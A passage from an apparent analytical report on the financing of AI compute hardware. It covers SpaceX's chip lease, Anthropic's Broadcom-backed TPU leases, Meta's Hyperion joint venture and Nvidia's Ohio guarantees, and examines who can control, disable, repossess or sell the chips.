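They don't mention subleasing either. KBRA describes triple-net leases that let the tenant sublet in a different data-centre financing, which involves $14 billion of notes on a property in Michigan. The landlord must consent if the new occupant is the landlord's own affiliate. Those leases are for buildings, but they show that investors in rated debt may accept subletting when the original tenant's promise to pay is strong enough.

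A ban on subleasing might not constrain SpaceX much. The company sells cloud services to outside customers, and a cloud contract is not necessarily a lease, as CoreWeave's accounts illustrate. SpaceX could therefore let another AI company run its own models on the chips without subleasing them. To prevent that, the lessor would need a clause restricting use by third parties.

### Taking the chips after a default

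Investors see some risk that SpaceX will default, although it is not close to doing so. In late October the cost of insuring its debt reached a record 2.66% a year, which NDTV Profit calls more typical of a junk-rated borrower.

The lessor's remedies depend on whether the deal is a true lease or a loan. The Uniform Commercial Code and federal bankruptcy law provide the starting points below, and the contract can add to them.

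| After a default | True lease (Article 2A) | Secured loan (Article 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Taking possession | Through a court, or without one if there is no breach of the peace | The same |
| Disabling the equipment where it stands | Allowed, under the same limit | The same |
| Money left over after a sale | The lessor keeps it | SpaceX or its other creditors receive it |
| Shortfall after a sale | The lessor can claim damages | SpaceX normally owes the difference |
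| If SpaceX is in bankruptcy | It must either keep the lease and make good its defaults, or give the chips back | A court may let it keep the chips and pay their value over time |

"Self-help", meaning repossession without a court order, is easier with a car parked in the street than with a rack in a guarded building. It must not involve a breach of the peace, which the code does not define, but courts have commonly found one where a creditor broke a lock or continued over the debtor's objection. Under Article 9, the debtor cannot waive this protection in advance. A lessor whose chips are in a SpaceX data centre would therefore need SpaceX's cooperation or a court order.

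An Article 9 creditor can also require the debtor to gather the collateral and hand it over at a reasonably convenient place. This right is more useful against a solvent company that fears a lawsuit than against one that no longer has the money or engineers to comply.

### Switching chips off from a distance

Section 9-609 lets a secured creditor "render equipment unusable" after a default without removing it, and section 2A-525 gives a lessor a similar right. Both rights suit heavy machinery that is expensive to move. Neither section specifies a method for disabling the equipment, so a remote command could qualify. A remote command also carries less risk of a confrontation than sending people to the site.

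The legal right is little use without technical access. The lessor would need an administrator account, or a mechanism in the hardware or its software that keeps the chips from running without the lessor's approval. No published report on the deal mentions either, and SpaceX has good reason to refuse both. A lessor's login would be a security weakness in a cluster that trains valuable models, and a mistaken command could stop the whole cluster.

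State law may add conditions. Connecticut's version of the code, for example, permits "electronic self-help" only if the debtor has separately agreed to it and received notice. A creditor that disabled machines without a default could owe damages, and one that entered the system without authorisation could break computer-crime laws.

Switching off the cluster would also end the income the lessor needs, while the chips kept losing value. KBRA says the central question for such deals is whether the hardware and the platform around it can keep producing compute that earns money. Threatening to disable the cluster might get a reluctant debtor to negotiate, but doing it would usually hurt both sides.

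### The bankruptcy stay

A bankruptcy filing would remove these options, at least temporarily. Section 362 of the US Bankruptcy Code imposes an automatic stay that bars creditors from seizing or controlling the debtor's property, and almost certainly from disabling it remotely. A creditor must ask the court to lift the stay. The hell-or-high-water clause does not override it.

The difference between a lease and a loan affects payments during bankruptcy. A company that reorganises under Chapter 11 must generally resume meeting its obligations under a true equipment lease 60 days after filing, even if it hasn't decided whether to keep the lease. A secured lender has no such right to its regular payments. It can ask for "adequate protection", such as cash payments to offset the collateral's loss of value, but the parties may then argue about how fast AI chips lose value. With the cheap purchase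 option, Apollo's entity would probably be treated as a secured lender.

The repayment schedule provides some cushion. For every $100 of equipment, SpaceX owes $85 at the start, $67 after one year, $49 after two and $31 after three. If the chips are still worth half their original price after two years, selling them then could just about repay the lenders, before costs. According to Faisal, KBRA considers the price in a forced sale uncertain. That price is also likely to be lowest when the lenders most need the money, because a collapse in compute prices could both push SpaceX towards default and make its chips hard to sell.

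### What a repossessed cluster needs

If the lessor obtains a court order and the stay no longer applies, it owns or controls racks it cannot run, because SpaceX owns the building and power supply and employs the administrators. To operate the machines where they are, the lessor needs a right to occupy the site, electricity and cooling, the administrator credentials, and a contractor who can run the cluster. If SpaceX's own workloads are still on the machines, someone must also remove SpaceX's data and models.

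Moving them is no easier, because a buyer of NVL72 racks needs a data centre with enough power and liquid cooling, and such sites are scarce. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that SpaceX's own planned data centres did not have enough electricity lined up. SpaceX is also developing a custom rack called Kessel. If any leased chips were installed in Kessel racks, other operators might find those racks harder to use than Nvidia's standard product.

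According to KBRA's *AI Compute Financings*, the value of chips that still work when a contract ends depends on whether customers would keep paying an attractive price for them. The agency considers how interchangeable the chips are, what switching would cost and how much computing they deliver per unit of electricity. Most of these questions also apply to a repossessed cluster, but the lessor would have less time to answer them. The cheapest solution may be to let SpaceX, or whoever takes over its business, keep running the machines under a new payment plan.

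### How CoreWeave's lenders compare

CoreWeave's lenders, by contrast, have a pledge over the shares in its GPU-owning subsidiaries, so after a default they could sell those shares instead of the machines. The buyer would get a company that already owns the chips, and nobody would need to move them. The buyer would also get any customer contracts and data-centre leases that the subsidiary itself had signed, though terms on a change of ownership could complicate this.

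The source of the money differs too. In December 2026 CoreWeave was working on a $4.3 billion chip-backed loan linked to a contract with Meta, and demand well exceeded that amount. On 1 December CoreWeave's ordinary bonds due in 2031 yielded 16.57%, which suggests investors seriously doubted the company itself. Lenders presumably wanted a claim connected to Meta's payments. If CoreWeave failed, Meta might still want the computing capacity and pay a new operator for it.

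Saturn's noteholders rely on SpaceX as lessee, operator and main user, so if SpaceX fails, they may lose all three at once. This makes their claim on the chips harder to use than the claim CoreWeave's lenders hold, although SpaceX is a much stronger company than CoreWeave. CoreWeave's lenders still need an operator, because the share pledge alone does not give them the parent company's engineers. They may also have to deal with a separate site host.

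### Which powers the lessor has

| Power | While SpaceX pays | After a default |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the workloads | No | No power to direct SpaceX's workloads; after repossession, it can choose a new lessee |
| Enter and administer | No administration; perhaps a right to inspect | Entry with SpaceX's consent or a court order; administration only with credentials and an operator |
| Switch off | No | A legal right, but no known technical means |
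| Move | No; perhaps a veto over some moves | Yes, once it has possession |
| Sell | Its own interest, subject to SpaceX's lease and purchase option | Yes; on a loan, any surplus goes to SpaceX or its other creditors |
| Take back | No | Yes, subject to the bankruptcy stay |

SpaceX's option to buy the chips removes the lessor's usual power to take them back when the lease ends. Apollo's entity can expect to recover them only if SpaceX defaults or declines to buy them, whereas Valor may be able to recover its chips when its leases end. Apollo's entity never gains the right to choose SpaceX's workloads, because even a default entitles it only to the machines and the money.

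## The TPU leases for Anthropic

In June 2026 Apollo and Blackstone arranged about $35 billion to buy AI hardware that Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, will lease for five years. The hardware uses tensor processing units (TPUs), accelerators that Google developed with the chip company Broadcom. The deal, known as Big Sky, divides the roles among more firms than SpaceX's lease does. An SPV holds title, Broadcom guarantees most of the debt, Fluidstack rents the data centres, and Google backs Fluidstack's rent. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom may take over the lease, so a guarantor could come to decide how the chips are used.

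### How an SPV came to own the chips

None of the main companies wanted the hardware on its books, according to The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet*, which summarises *Financial Times* reporting. Anthropic had no credit rating and could not borrow enough to buy the chips. Google was already spending record sums, and Broadcom did not want to tie up its money in racks that it resells.

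Atlas SP Partners, Apollo's structured-finance unit, formed a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) to buy roughly one gigawatt of TPU hardware, or about a million chips. According to 董 in *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, Atlas put in $0.8 billion of equity, which in effect made it the SPV's owner. That equity is about 2% of the money, and lenders supply the rest.

Anthropic had probably agreed to lease the racks before it was settled who would own them. In its quarterly report of June 2026, Broadcom wrote that it had arranged for Apollo to "take on" contracts to buy the racks and the related leases to a customer. Ownership can also change later while the machines, the site and the user stay the same, so a registry based on title could need frequent updates that contain no information about use.

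Atlas's small stake could still be valuable. If Anthropic's rent repays all the debt and the chips are then worth 10% of what they cost, the SPV would own $3.5 billion of hardware, more than four times what Atlas invested. The SPV would keep that value only if Anthropic cannot buy the chips cheaply, as SpaceX apparently can under its lease. The published accounts of Big Sky do not mention such an option.

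### Three classes of notes

The SPV borrows $34.5 billion through three classes of notes:

- **A1, $6 billion:** banks bought these at one percentage point above the yield on US government bonds.
- **A2, $24 billion:** insurers and other investors receive 5.75% a year.
- **B, $4.5 billion:** investors receive 8.5%, but are paid only after the holders of A1 and A2.

Broadcom supports the A1 and A2 notes but not the B notes. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) points out that the gap of 2.75 percentage points between A2 and B reflects both Broadcom's support and the right to be paid first. The support therefore saves at most 2.75 points, or $660 million a year on $24 billion of notes.

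The lenders pay in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, and Epoch AI expects them to have paid around $24 billion by summer 2027. The staging keeps the debt roughly in line with the hardware that secures it. As in SpaceX's lease, it may also give the lenders some leverage before each payment. The Paypers reports that some investors declined to take part because of the staging, which can reduce their return.

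### What happens if Anthropic stops paying

Broadcom's promise has the name "residual value support", but a default triggers it, so it also works as a guarantee of Anthropic's credit. The steps are as follows:

1. Anthropic misses its rent and does not make up the payment within a set period.
2. Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold.
3. If there is a sale, the proceeds go first to the A1 and A2 noteholders.
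4. If the proceeds do not cover what those noteholders are owed, Broadcom pays the difference, up to a maximum of $29 billion.

If the full $30 billion of senior debt is outstanding and the chips sell for $18 billion, about half their purchase price, Broadcom pays the remaining $12 billion and the senior noteholders lose nothing. The B noteholders lose all $4.5 billion, and Atlas loses its equity. The table shows how the result changes with the sale price, excluding legal costs and unpaid interest.

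| Chips sell for | Broadcom pays | A1 and A2 holders receive | B holders receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $20 billion | $30 billion | Nothing |
| $18 billion | $12 billion | $30 billion | Nothing |
| $32 billion | Nothing | $30 billion | $2 billion |
| $36 billion | Nothing | $30 billion | $4.5 billion |

If the senior debt reached $30 billion and the chips were worthless, Broadcom's cap would leave the senior noteholders $1 billion short. The debt may never reach that amount, because Anthropic will already be paying rent on the first racks when the last ones arrive. Broadcom says its exposure will rise as the racks go into service and fall as Anthropic pays.

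The Paypers describes the support differently, as a promise to cover interest if Anthropic falls short. Both descriptions could be right. A bankruptcy stay could delay the sale of the chips for months, and the noteholders would want someone to pay the interest in the meantime. Broadcom describes a backstop for the customer's "lease obligations", a term broad enough to include both.

Taking over the lease would make Broadcom the lessee. It could then offer the racks to another AI company or use them itself. Whether this is cheaper than a sale depends on the rent a new customer would pay. In the example, a sale costs Broadcom $12 billion. If it took over the lease and had to pay the full rent, it would owe $34.5 billion in today's money, so to match the cost of a sale it would need a new customer whose rent was worth at least $22.5 billion. That is $4.5 billion more than the sale price, because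 the full rent would also repay the B noteholders, to whom Broadcom has promised nothing.

A working cluster could well be worth that much more than racks a buyer must remove and install elsewhere. But Broadcom would also need the building, which other firms control.

### The former mining sites

Anthropic's leased racks will be in five US data centres. Several of the data centres' developers began as cryptocurrency miners and already had large power connections, which take years to obtain. The locations come from *Google’s backstops underpin $45 billion chip deal for Anthropic*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, and the other figures come from Epoch AI.

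| Site | Location | Developer | Power for computers | Project debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | Near Buffalo, New York | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion |
| Barber Lake | Near Colorado City, Texas | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion |
| Abernathy | Abernathy, Texas | TeraWulf and Fluidstack | 168 MW | $1.3 billion |
| River Bend | St. Francisville, Louisiana | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.3 billion |
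| Meridian Arc | Sullivan County, Indiana | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion |

At each site, a project company borrows money to construct a building, which it owns and leases to Fluidstack. Anthropic pays Fluidstack, which pays the project company, which pays its lenders. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

The terms vary from site to site. If Fluidstack misses rent at Lake Mariner, Google can pay it and take over the lease, or pay a sum that ends the lease and reduces the project's debt. In return for its support, Google received rights to acquire shares in TeraWulf, the site's developer. Google could therefore become both the building's tenant and a part-owner of the developer, but neither would give it title to the racks inside.

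Anthropic's failure could therefore trigger two guarantees in turn. Broadcom's would apply when Anthropic stopped paying for the racks. Google's would apply only if Fluidstack also stopped paying for the buildings, which is likely if it has lost its main customer there. Broadcom might then hold the lease on the racks and Google the lease on the buildings. The two companies have developed TPUs together since 2016 and would have good reason to cooperate, but neither could run the cluster without the other's consent.

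The rack leases are also shorter than the building leases. Anthropic leases the racks for five years, while Fluidstack's first term at Lake Mariner is ten years, with two options to extend by five. When the rack leases end, the SPV may own a million used chips in buildings that Fluidstack still rents, and its easiest customer would be their current user.

Google has given such support beyond Anthropic's five sites. The Decoder counts ten projects in total, with 2.4 gigawatts of capacity, and says Google could owe up to $44 billion if every tenant defaulted. Google's balance sheet shows a liability of $815 million, because companies generally record a guarantee at its estimated value rather than the most they could owe. Nvidia has given guarantees too, for data-centre buildings in Ohio.

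### Who runs the racks

The operator's identity does not seem to be public. Apollo (2026) wrote in its announcement of the deal that the hardware would go into "Fluidstack-based sites" but did not name the company that would run it. Broadcom named neither the sites nor an operator in its account of the leases.

Fluidstack is the company most likely to do the physical work. Epoch AI writes that Anthropic pays Fluidstack for data-centre capacity and for "related deployment and operating services". These services could include installing racks, replacing failed parts and managing the network, or they could cover little more than cooling and electricity. Anthropic would presumably want to control the software and the administrator accounts itself, because its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) will be on the machines.

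How Fluidstack and Anthropic divide the work matters for any rule that puts duties on the operator. If Fluidstack's staff handle the machines but Anthropic's engineers hold the passwords, each company does only part of an operator's usual job. Fluidstack could disconnect a rack without knowing what it was computing, while the Anthropic engineers who would know could be hundreds of miles away.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic manages its computing capacity as "a single, shared resource" for research, training and customers. The prospectus therefore gives an outside analyst little basis for assigning particular racks to any one of these purposes.

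The hardware is also difficult to count because each company reports its own part of the deal and often leaves out the others' names. In *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, the newsletter writer capefearadvisors notes that Broadcom calls Anthropic only "a customer" when describing the guarantee. Google includes TPU hardware sales in its $462.3 billion of contracted cloud revenue without listing the buyers. An analyst may therefore not notice that several figures describe the same racks. Adding the buildings' 1.43 gigawatts to the hardware's one gigawatt would also be a mistake, because the buildings supply the hardware's power.

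### Project North Star

Big Sky covered only the first racks. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for several more gigawatts of TPU capacity, starting in 2027. On 26 October Blackstone and three banks announced $63 billion of financing, called Project North Star, for part of that capacity. A new SPV will buy about 1.5 gigawatts of TPUs and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic.

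Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026) puts the senior debt at about $43.5 billion. Most of the rest is roughly $18 billion of junior debt, half of it from Blackstone's funds. Two Anthropic subsidiaries signed the five-year leases and the parent company guaranteed the rent, according to Observer's *Why Blackstone's President Jon Gray Compares A.I. Chips to Airplanes* (2026). A regulator that looked for Anthropic's name among the lessees might therefore find the subsidiaries' names instead.

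Broadcom again supports the senior debt, but with a published formula. If Anthropic defaults and the racks are sold, Broadcom pays the difference between the sale price and 72.5% of what Anthropic still owes on the lease. For example, if Anthropic owes $60 billion, 72.5% of that is $43.5 billion. If the racks sell for $36 billion, Broadcom pays the remaining $7.5 billion. The senior debt is also $43.5 billion, which suggests the parties chose the percentage to protect only the senior lenders. In this example, the junior lenders would receive nothing. Broadcom estimates it could owe up to $43 billion once all the racks are in place.

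Broadcom can also take over the lease, as in Big Sky. Under certain conditions, it can sell the racks back to their original seller at a fixed price. Observer does not name the seller, but it is probably Google. If so, hardware that Anthropic had used to train Claude could end up with the developer of the competing Gemini models.

Lenders asked for better terms than on the Big Sky deal. Blackstone's funds will earn over 10% a year on the junior debt, compared with 8.5% on Big Sky's B notes. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) describes almost two months of difficult talks with the banks, which ended after Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, accepted higher interest rates and clarified the guarantee. The banks plan to sell about $22 billion of the debt as bonds after the chips arrive in 2027. The banks were also still struggling to sell part of the Big Sky debt.

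More deals of this kind will probably follow. Anthropic's prospectus lists about $161.2 billion of rent on Broadcom-related leases, before interest. Of this, $125.2 billion seems to be for the capacity that starts in 2027, and the remaining $36 billion is close to the cost of Big Sky. North Star finances about half of the $125.2 billion. According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, neither side can cancel the leases unless the other defaults. By contrast, Anthropic can largely cancel its rental of Nvidia-based capacity from xAI with 90 days' notice.

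### How Nvidia's programme compares

Big Sky also prompted Nvidia to act. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was furious that a rival had secured the money first and summoned Wall Street executives to California, according to Mint's *Wall Street pledged to mobilize $500 billion for Nvidia*. This led to the August 2026 programme, for which Nvidia signed memorandums with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. By November, the six firms had not provided any of the $500 billion. North Star is smaller, but its lenders have committed to a specific purchase.

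The guarantees protect against different risks. Broadcom's depends on how much the lessee still owes, while Nvidia's 25% floor, as Pinsent Masons describes it, depends on the chips' original cost. The table applies each rule to hardware that cost $100, using the North Star formula for Broadcom.

| Still owed on the lease | Hardware sells for | Broadcom's formula | Nvidia's 25% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
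| $80 | $40 | $18 | Nothing |
| $80 | $10 | $48 | $15 |
| $20 | $10 | $4.50 | $15 |

Broadcom takes on much more risk early in the lease, when a default would hurt lenders most. Nvidia's promise is worth more near the end, when the lessee has repaid most of the debt and the owner mainly cares about the resale price. That promise would suit a lessor that plans to lease the chips again.

### What say the guarantors gain

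No published term gives Broadcom or Google a say in what Anthropic runs on the TPUs while it pays the rent. A guarantor might ask for limits on use to protect the hardware's value, but a chip's resale price hardly depends on which model it was used to train. Broadcom's main financial interest is that Anthropic earns enough to pay the rent.

A default changes Broadcom's position more than it would an ordinary guarantor's, because Broadcom can take over the lease and with it the right to use the machines. Even if Broadcom prefers a sale, it seems to have considerable influence over what happens to the SPV's hardware. Broadcom lists "effecting a sale of the AI racks" among its own remedies, whereas 董 describes the SPV as the seller. The SPV probably transfers title, while Broadcom, which bears most of the loss from a low price, has a say in the decision to sell.

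The table combines these terms with what is usual in equipment leases.

| Power | While Anthropic pays | After Anthropic defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the workloads | Anthropic | Broadcom or its new customer, if it takes over the lease; otherwise the buyer |
| Enter and administer | Probably Fluidstack for physical work and Anthropic for software | The new lessee or buyer, with access from whoever rents the building |
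| Switch off | Anthropic; Fluidstack and the site's owner could cut the power | The same firms until someone else takes over; the SPV has a legal right but no known technical means |
| Move | Anthropic, perhaps only with the SPV's consent | The new lessee, perhaps with consent, or the buyer |
| Sell | The SPV, subject to the lease | The SPV, probably at Broadcom's request |
| Take back | No one | The SPV, unless Broadcom takes over the lease |

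Both guarantors have other ways to influence Anthropic. Google owns roughly 14% of the company and sells it cloud services. Broadcom has agreed to provide up to $42 billion through notes that can convert into Anthropic shares, though it may bring in a partner to supply the money, according to TradingPedia's *Broadcom Lines Up $42B in Chip Financing for Anthropic* (2026). At the $2 trillion valuation that TradingPedia mentions, $42 billion would buy about 2% of Anthropic, which would bring little voting power and no access to the machines. Broadcom probably has more leverage as the supplier of racks that Anthropic is still waiting for.

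## Meta's Hyperion data centre

In Anthropic's TPU leases, an SPV owns chips that are housed in other companies' buildings. Meta has nearly the opposite arrangement at Hyperion, its largest data-centre campus, in Richland Parish, Louisiana. A joint venture owns the buildings, and Meta probably owns the chips. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital hold 80% of the venture, and Meta holds 20%. Meta manages the construction and the property, will be the only tenant, and has promised to cover part of any fall in the campus's value if it leaves. Even so, Meta keeps the venture out of its consolidated accounts.

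### How the venture works

Meta (2025) announced in October that the partners would share about $27 billion of development costs in proportion to their stakes. Meta had begun construction alone and put the land and unfinished buildings into the venture. These were worth $4.3 billion after liabilities, according to the annual report quoted in InvestSkill's *META 10-K Deep Dive*. Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion in cash, and Meta took out $2.55 billion. Meta's net contribution was therefore $1.75 billion, or 20% of the partners' combined net contribution.

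An SPV called Beignet Investor raised most of Blue Owl's money by selling $27.3 billion of bonds. The bonds pay 6.58% a year and mature in 2049, according to *Data Centers*, a presentation at Columbia Business School by the economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026). Blue Owl's share of the building costs is about $21.6 billion. The bonds presumably raise more than that because Beignet owes some $1.8 billion a year in interest and receives no rent until 2029.

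Accounts of the ownership chain differ. The newsletter writer findvalue23, in *Study*, says that Meta and Blue Owl's funds jointly own Beignet, and that Beignet owns Laidley, the company that will own the finished campus. Wallstreetcn's *"Implicit Guarantee" but "Not Consolidated"!* (2025), which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* column, says that Beignet holds only Blue Owl's stake. The *Journal*'s version fits Meta's announcement better, because Meta described the bonds as part of the capital that Blue Owl would raise. In either case, Meta's landlord seems to be Laidley.

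Meta has committed to rent the whole campus for four years from 2029, for a total of about $12.31 billion, and can extend the lease to a total of 20 years. Leases on data centres of this size typically last at least ten years, according to Bisnow's *Meta Pushes Its Largest Data Center Project Off Its Books*. To make up for the short commitment, Meta gave the venture a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operation. The guarantee starts at about $28 billion and falls over time.

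Meta also carries much of the construction risk. According to findvalue23, Meta must pay rent from June 2029 even if the buildings are late, in return for credits that it recovers gradually. It also covers any costs above 105% of the budget.

### Who owns the chips

According to Meta's announcement, the $27 billion pays for buildings and "long-lived power, cooling, and connectivity infrastructure". The announcement does not mention chips. *Kirkland Represents Blue Owl on Joint Venture with Meta*, from Blue Owl's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, describes the project in the same way.

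The size of the venture's budget also suggests that it excludes the computing equipment. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt data centre for AI training costs about $2.6 billion for the building and its power infrastructure, plus $5.6 billion for the computing equipment. Hyperion's planned capacity is 2.064 gigawatts, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*. At the same cost per megawatt, its buildings and power would cost $26.8 billion, almost exactly the venture's budget, and its computing equipment would cost about $58 billion more. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+* that Meta raised its investment in the campus to more than $50 billion in July 2026. That figure presumably covers more than the venture's original buildings.

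Meta usually owns its computing equipment. At the end of March 2026, it had servers and network assets on its books that had cost $106 billion. So it will probably own Hyperion's chips too, though this is an inference. Meta could lease them from another SPV, as SpaceX and Anthropic do, and the lease on the buildings would not show this.

If Meta does own the chips, the six powers divide as follows while it rents the campus.

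| Power | Over the buildings | Over the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the workloads | Meta decides what to install | Meta |
| Enter and administer | Meta, as tenant and property manager | Meta |
| Switch off | Meta | Meta |
| Move | Not possible | Meta |
| Sell | The venture, subject to Meta's leases | Meta |
| Take back | The venture, after a default or when a lease ends | No one |

This venture would find it harder than most landlords to cut the power or lock out its tenant, because the tenant also manages the property.

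### Why Meta does not consolidate the venture

As with CoreWeave's joint venture in New Jersey, the answer under ASC 810 depends on both exposure and power.

In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Meta put its maximum loss at $45.99 billion, well above the cost of the campus. This total consists of its $2.37 billion stake, the $12.31 billion of rent, up to about $28 billion under the guarantee, and roughly $3.3 billion that it still has to contribute.

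The decision therefore depends on whether Meta has the power to direct the activities that matter most. Meta's annual report for 2025 states that it does not. The quarterly report explains that these activities are "decisions pertaining to remarketing the data center campus", such as negotiating with future tenants and selling individual properties. Wallstreetcn reports that Blue Owl controls the venture's board, so Blue Owl would presumably make those decisions.

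There is a reasonable argument for this, even though Meta is building the campus for itself. While Meta is the tenant, the venture collects the agreed rent however well Meta runs its AI business. Meta also pays for any large cost overrun. The venture's results are much less certain after Meta leaves, when the venture must find another tenant or a buyer. Meta has committed to rent only until 2033, and the bonds run for 16 years beyond that.

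### The auditor and the critics

Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the accounts without qualification but listed the decision as a "critical audit matter", meaning a material item that requires especially difficult judgement. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), an opinion column in a financial trade magazine, quotes EY as calling the audit of this decision "especially challenging". The column calls the decision borderline and warns that another auditor could require a company to consolidate a similar venture.

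The *Wall Street Journal* called EY's remark a red flag. In *Beyond the hype*, a joint reply from two accounting newsletters, deepquarry and McKenna disagree because auditors apply EY's label to difficult judgements whether or not the accounting is aggressive. They take no position on Meta's conclusion. EY's remark is good evidence that the decision was hard, but not that Meta got it wrong.

The critics' better argument is based on the terms of the deal. According to Wallstreetcn, the *Journal*'s column argued that the project's success depends on Meta, which knows how to build and run data centres, while Blue Owl is a financier. Meta also bears the cost overruns and guarantees the value of the campus. David Gonzales of the rating agency Moody's similarly said in IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026) that the accounting "is not in line with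 the expected economics of this transaction".

A company can be the best operator of a building and still have no right to choose the next tenant, so expertise alone does not answer Meta's point. The renewal options are a more serious problem for Meta. The venture has to remarket the campus only if Meta leaves, and Meta alone decides whether to leave as long as it pays its rent. If the venture then sells at a low price, Meta covers much of the loss. Meta can reply that deciding to leave is different from directing the sale, and that a guarantor who bears losses without making the decisions meets only half of the test.

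Meta's conclusion therefore seems defensible under ASC 810. But the standard's test is who directs the activities that most affect the venture's profits, and at Hyperion that may not be the company that runs the data centre. A regulator that used the accounting result to identify who controls the data centre would focus on Blue Owl, even though the machines and staff are Meta's.

Meta is using the structure again despite the dispute. In July 2026, it announced a venture with the investment firm BlackRock for a one-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas (Meta, 2026). Meta will again manage construction and property, and will be the only occupant at first. Perera (2026), in *THE CLOCKS ON ONE BUILDING*, reports the same 80/20 split, four-year leases and 16-year guarantee.

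### If Meta leaves after four years

If Meta pays its $12.31 billion of rent and leaves in 2033, the guarantee applies, provided certain other conditions are met. Meta has not published the guaranteed amount for each year, but if it had fallen from $28 billion to $24 billion by then and the campus were worth $18 billion, Meta would pay the $6 billion difference.

Under an ordinary 20-year lease at the same rent, Meta would still owe about $3.08 billion a year for 16 years. At a discount rate of 6.58%, those payments are worth about $30 billion in 2033. Meta could reduce the cost by subletting. The table is based on the assumption that Meta could sublet for the full value of the campus, and it excludes Meta's 20% stake in the venture.

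| Campus is worth | Cost of leaving: short lease with guarantee | Cost of leaving: 20-year lease |
|---|---|---|
| $26 billion | Nothing | $4 billion |
| $18 billion | $6 billion | $12 billion |
| $10 billion | $14 billion | $20 billion |
| Nothing | $24 billion | $30 billion |

Once the campus's value drops below $24 billion, Meta bears every further dollar of decline under either contract. The short lease mainly helps Meta when the campus has kept its value, because Meta can then leave without paying anything. Bond investors seem to regard the two contracts as close substitutes. Clifford Chance (2026), a law firm that advised on the financing, groups deals with a residual value guarantee together with deals in which the tenant or its parent guarantees the lease outright. It says the bond's rating follows the tenant's credit in both. S&P rated Beignet's bonds A+, one step below Meta's rating.

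A 20-year lease would put 20 years of rent on Meta's balance sheet when it began. With the four-year lease, Meta has to count a renewal only when it is "reasonably certain", and the guarantee only when a payment is "probable". Van Nieuwerburgh calls the result a "probability vacuum" because, he argues, Meta is bound to face either more rent or a payment under the guarantee, yet neither appears on its balance sheet.

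That goes slightly too far, because Meta could also leave while the campus is worth more than the guaranteed amount, and would then owe nothing. But the accounts do have a gap. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Meta renews, a 20% chance that it leaves and pays under the guarantee, and a 20% chance that it leaves and pays nothing. If "reasonably certain" means at least 70%, as Van Nieuwerburgh assumes, neither obligation is likely enough to record, even though there is an 80% chance that Meta will have to pay one of them.

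S&P added nothing to Meta's debt for the guarantee, because an outside appraisal valued the campus well above the guaranteed amount. This is reassuring only if the campus keeps its value. Meta would be most likely to leave if demand for AI computing collapsed, and a collapse would also lower the price of a huge data centre in rural Louisiana.

If Meta leaves, it can take its chips or scrap them. The first chips would be about four years old by then, and Van Nieuwerburgh notes that the lease term matches the replacement cycle for computing equipment. The venture would keep the buildings, cooling and power connection, and the next tenant would have to bring its own machines.

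### Nvidia's guarantees in Ohio

Meta guarantees the value of buildings that it occupies and partly owns, whereas Nvidia has guaranteed buildings in Pike County, Ohio, that it will neither own nor occupy. SB Energy, a developer owned by the Japanese investment company SoftBank, will build, own and operate a data centre there and lease it for 20 years to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. According to Nvidia's law firm, Latham & Watkins (2026), Nvidia will be the only supplier of computing equipment at the site.

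Nvidia told the US securities regulator that its payments under the guarantees could not exceed $105 billion in total, according to Pulse 2.0's *Nvidia Backs OpenAI's Ohio AI Campus With Up To $105 Billion Guarantee*. The support covers land, power and building shells for the first 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity. Hong (2026) writes in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* that Nvidia had reportedly considered a guarantee of roughly $250 billion.

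The newsletter writer Perera (2026) describes the terms using SB Energy's and Nvidia's regulatory filings. The cap applies to nine buildings combined. Vela I Holdings, an OpenAI affiliate, is the tenant of the first building, and another OpenAI company guarantees its lease. SB Energy says that OpenAI's guarantors lack investment-grade ratings and that SB Energy's own ability to finance the campus depends in significant part on Nvidia.

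Nvidia's guarantee begins only when a building is complete, and Nvidia expects the first to be completed in the financial year that starts on 31 January 2028. If Vela then stopped paying, SB Energy would have to notify both Vela and Nvidia. Vela would have a period in which to pay, followed by a period in which Nvidia could pay the rent itself to keep the lease in force. Nvidia's main payment would fall due only after both periods had ended and Nvidia had checked the claim. By 17 November 2026 Nvidia had paid nothing under the guarantees.

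Meta can trigger its own guarantee by deciding to leave, while Nvidia's takes effect only if OpenAI's affiliate defaults. In return for its guarantee, Nvidia gets a large customer for its chips. As exclusive supplier, it also has influence over which hardware goes into the buildings. Broadcom's guarantee on Anthropic's racks does not by itself provide that influence. No published term lets Nvidia decide what OpenAI runs on the hardware. Nvidia's role as supplier also does not determine who will own the chips, since OpenAI could buy them or lease them from someone else.

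Under the guarantee for the first building, SB Energy may sell the building with its lease and keep the right to any later payment from Nvidia, if the buyer agrees in writing. If the tenant then stopped paying, any payment from Nvidia would go to SB Energy instead of the building's new owner.

### Finding Hyperion in a list of owners

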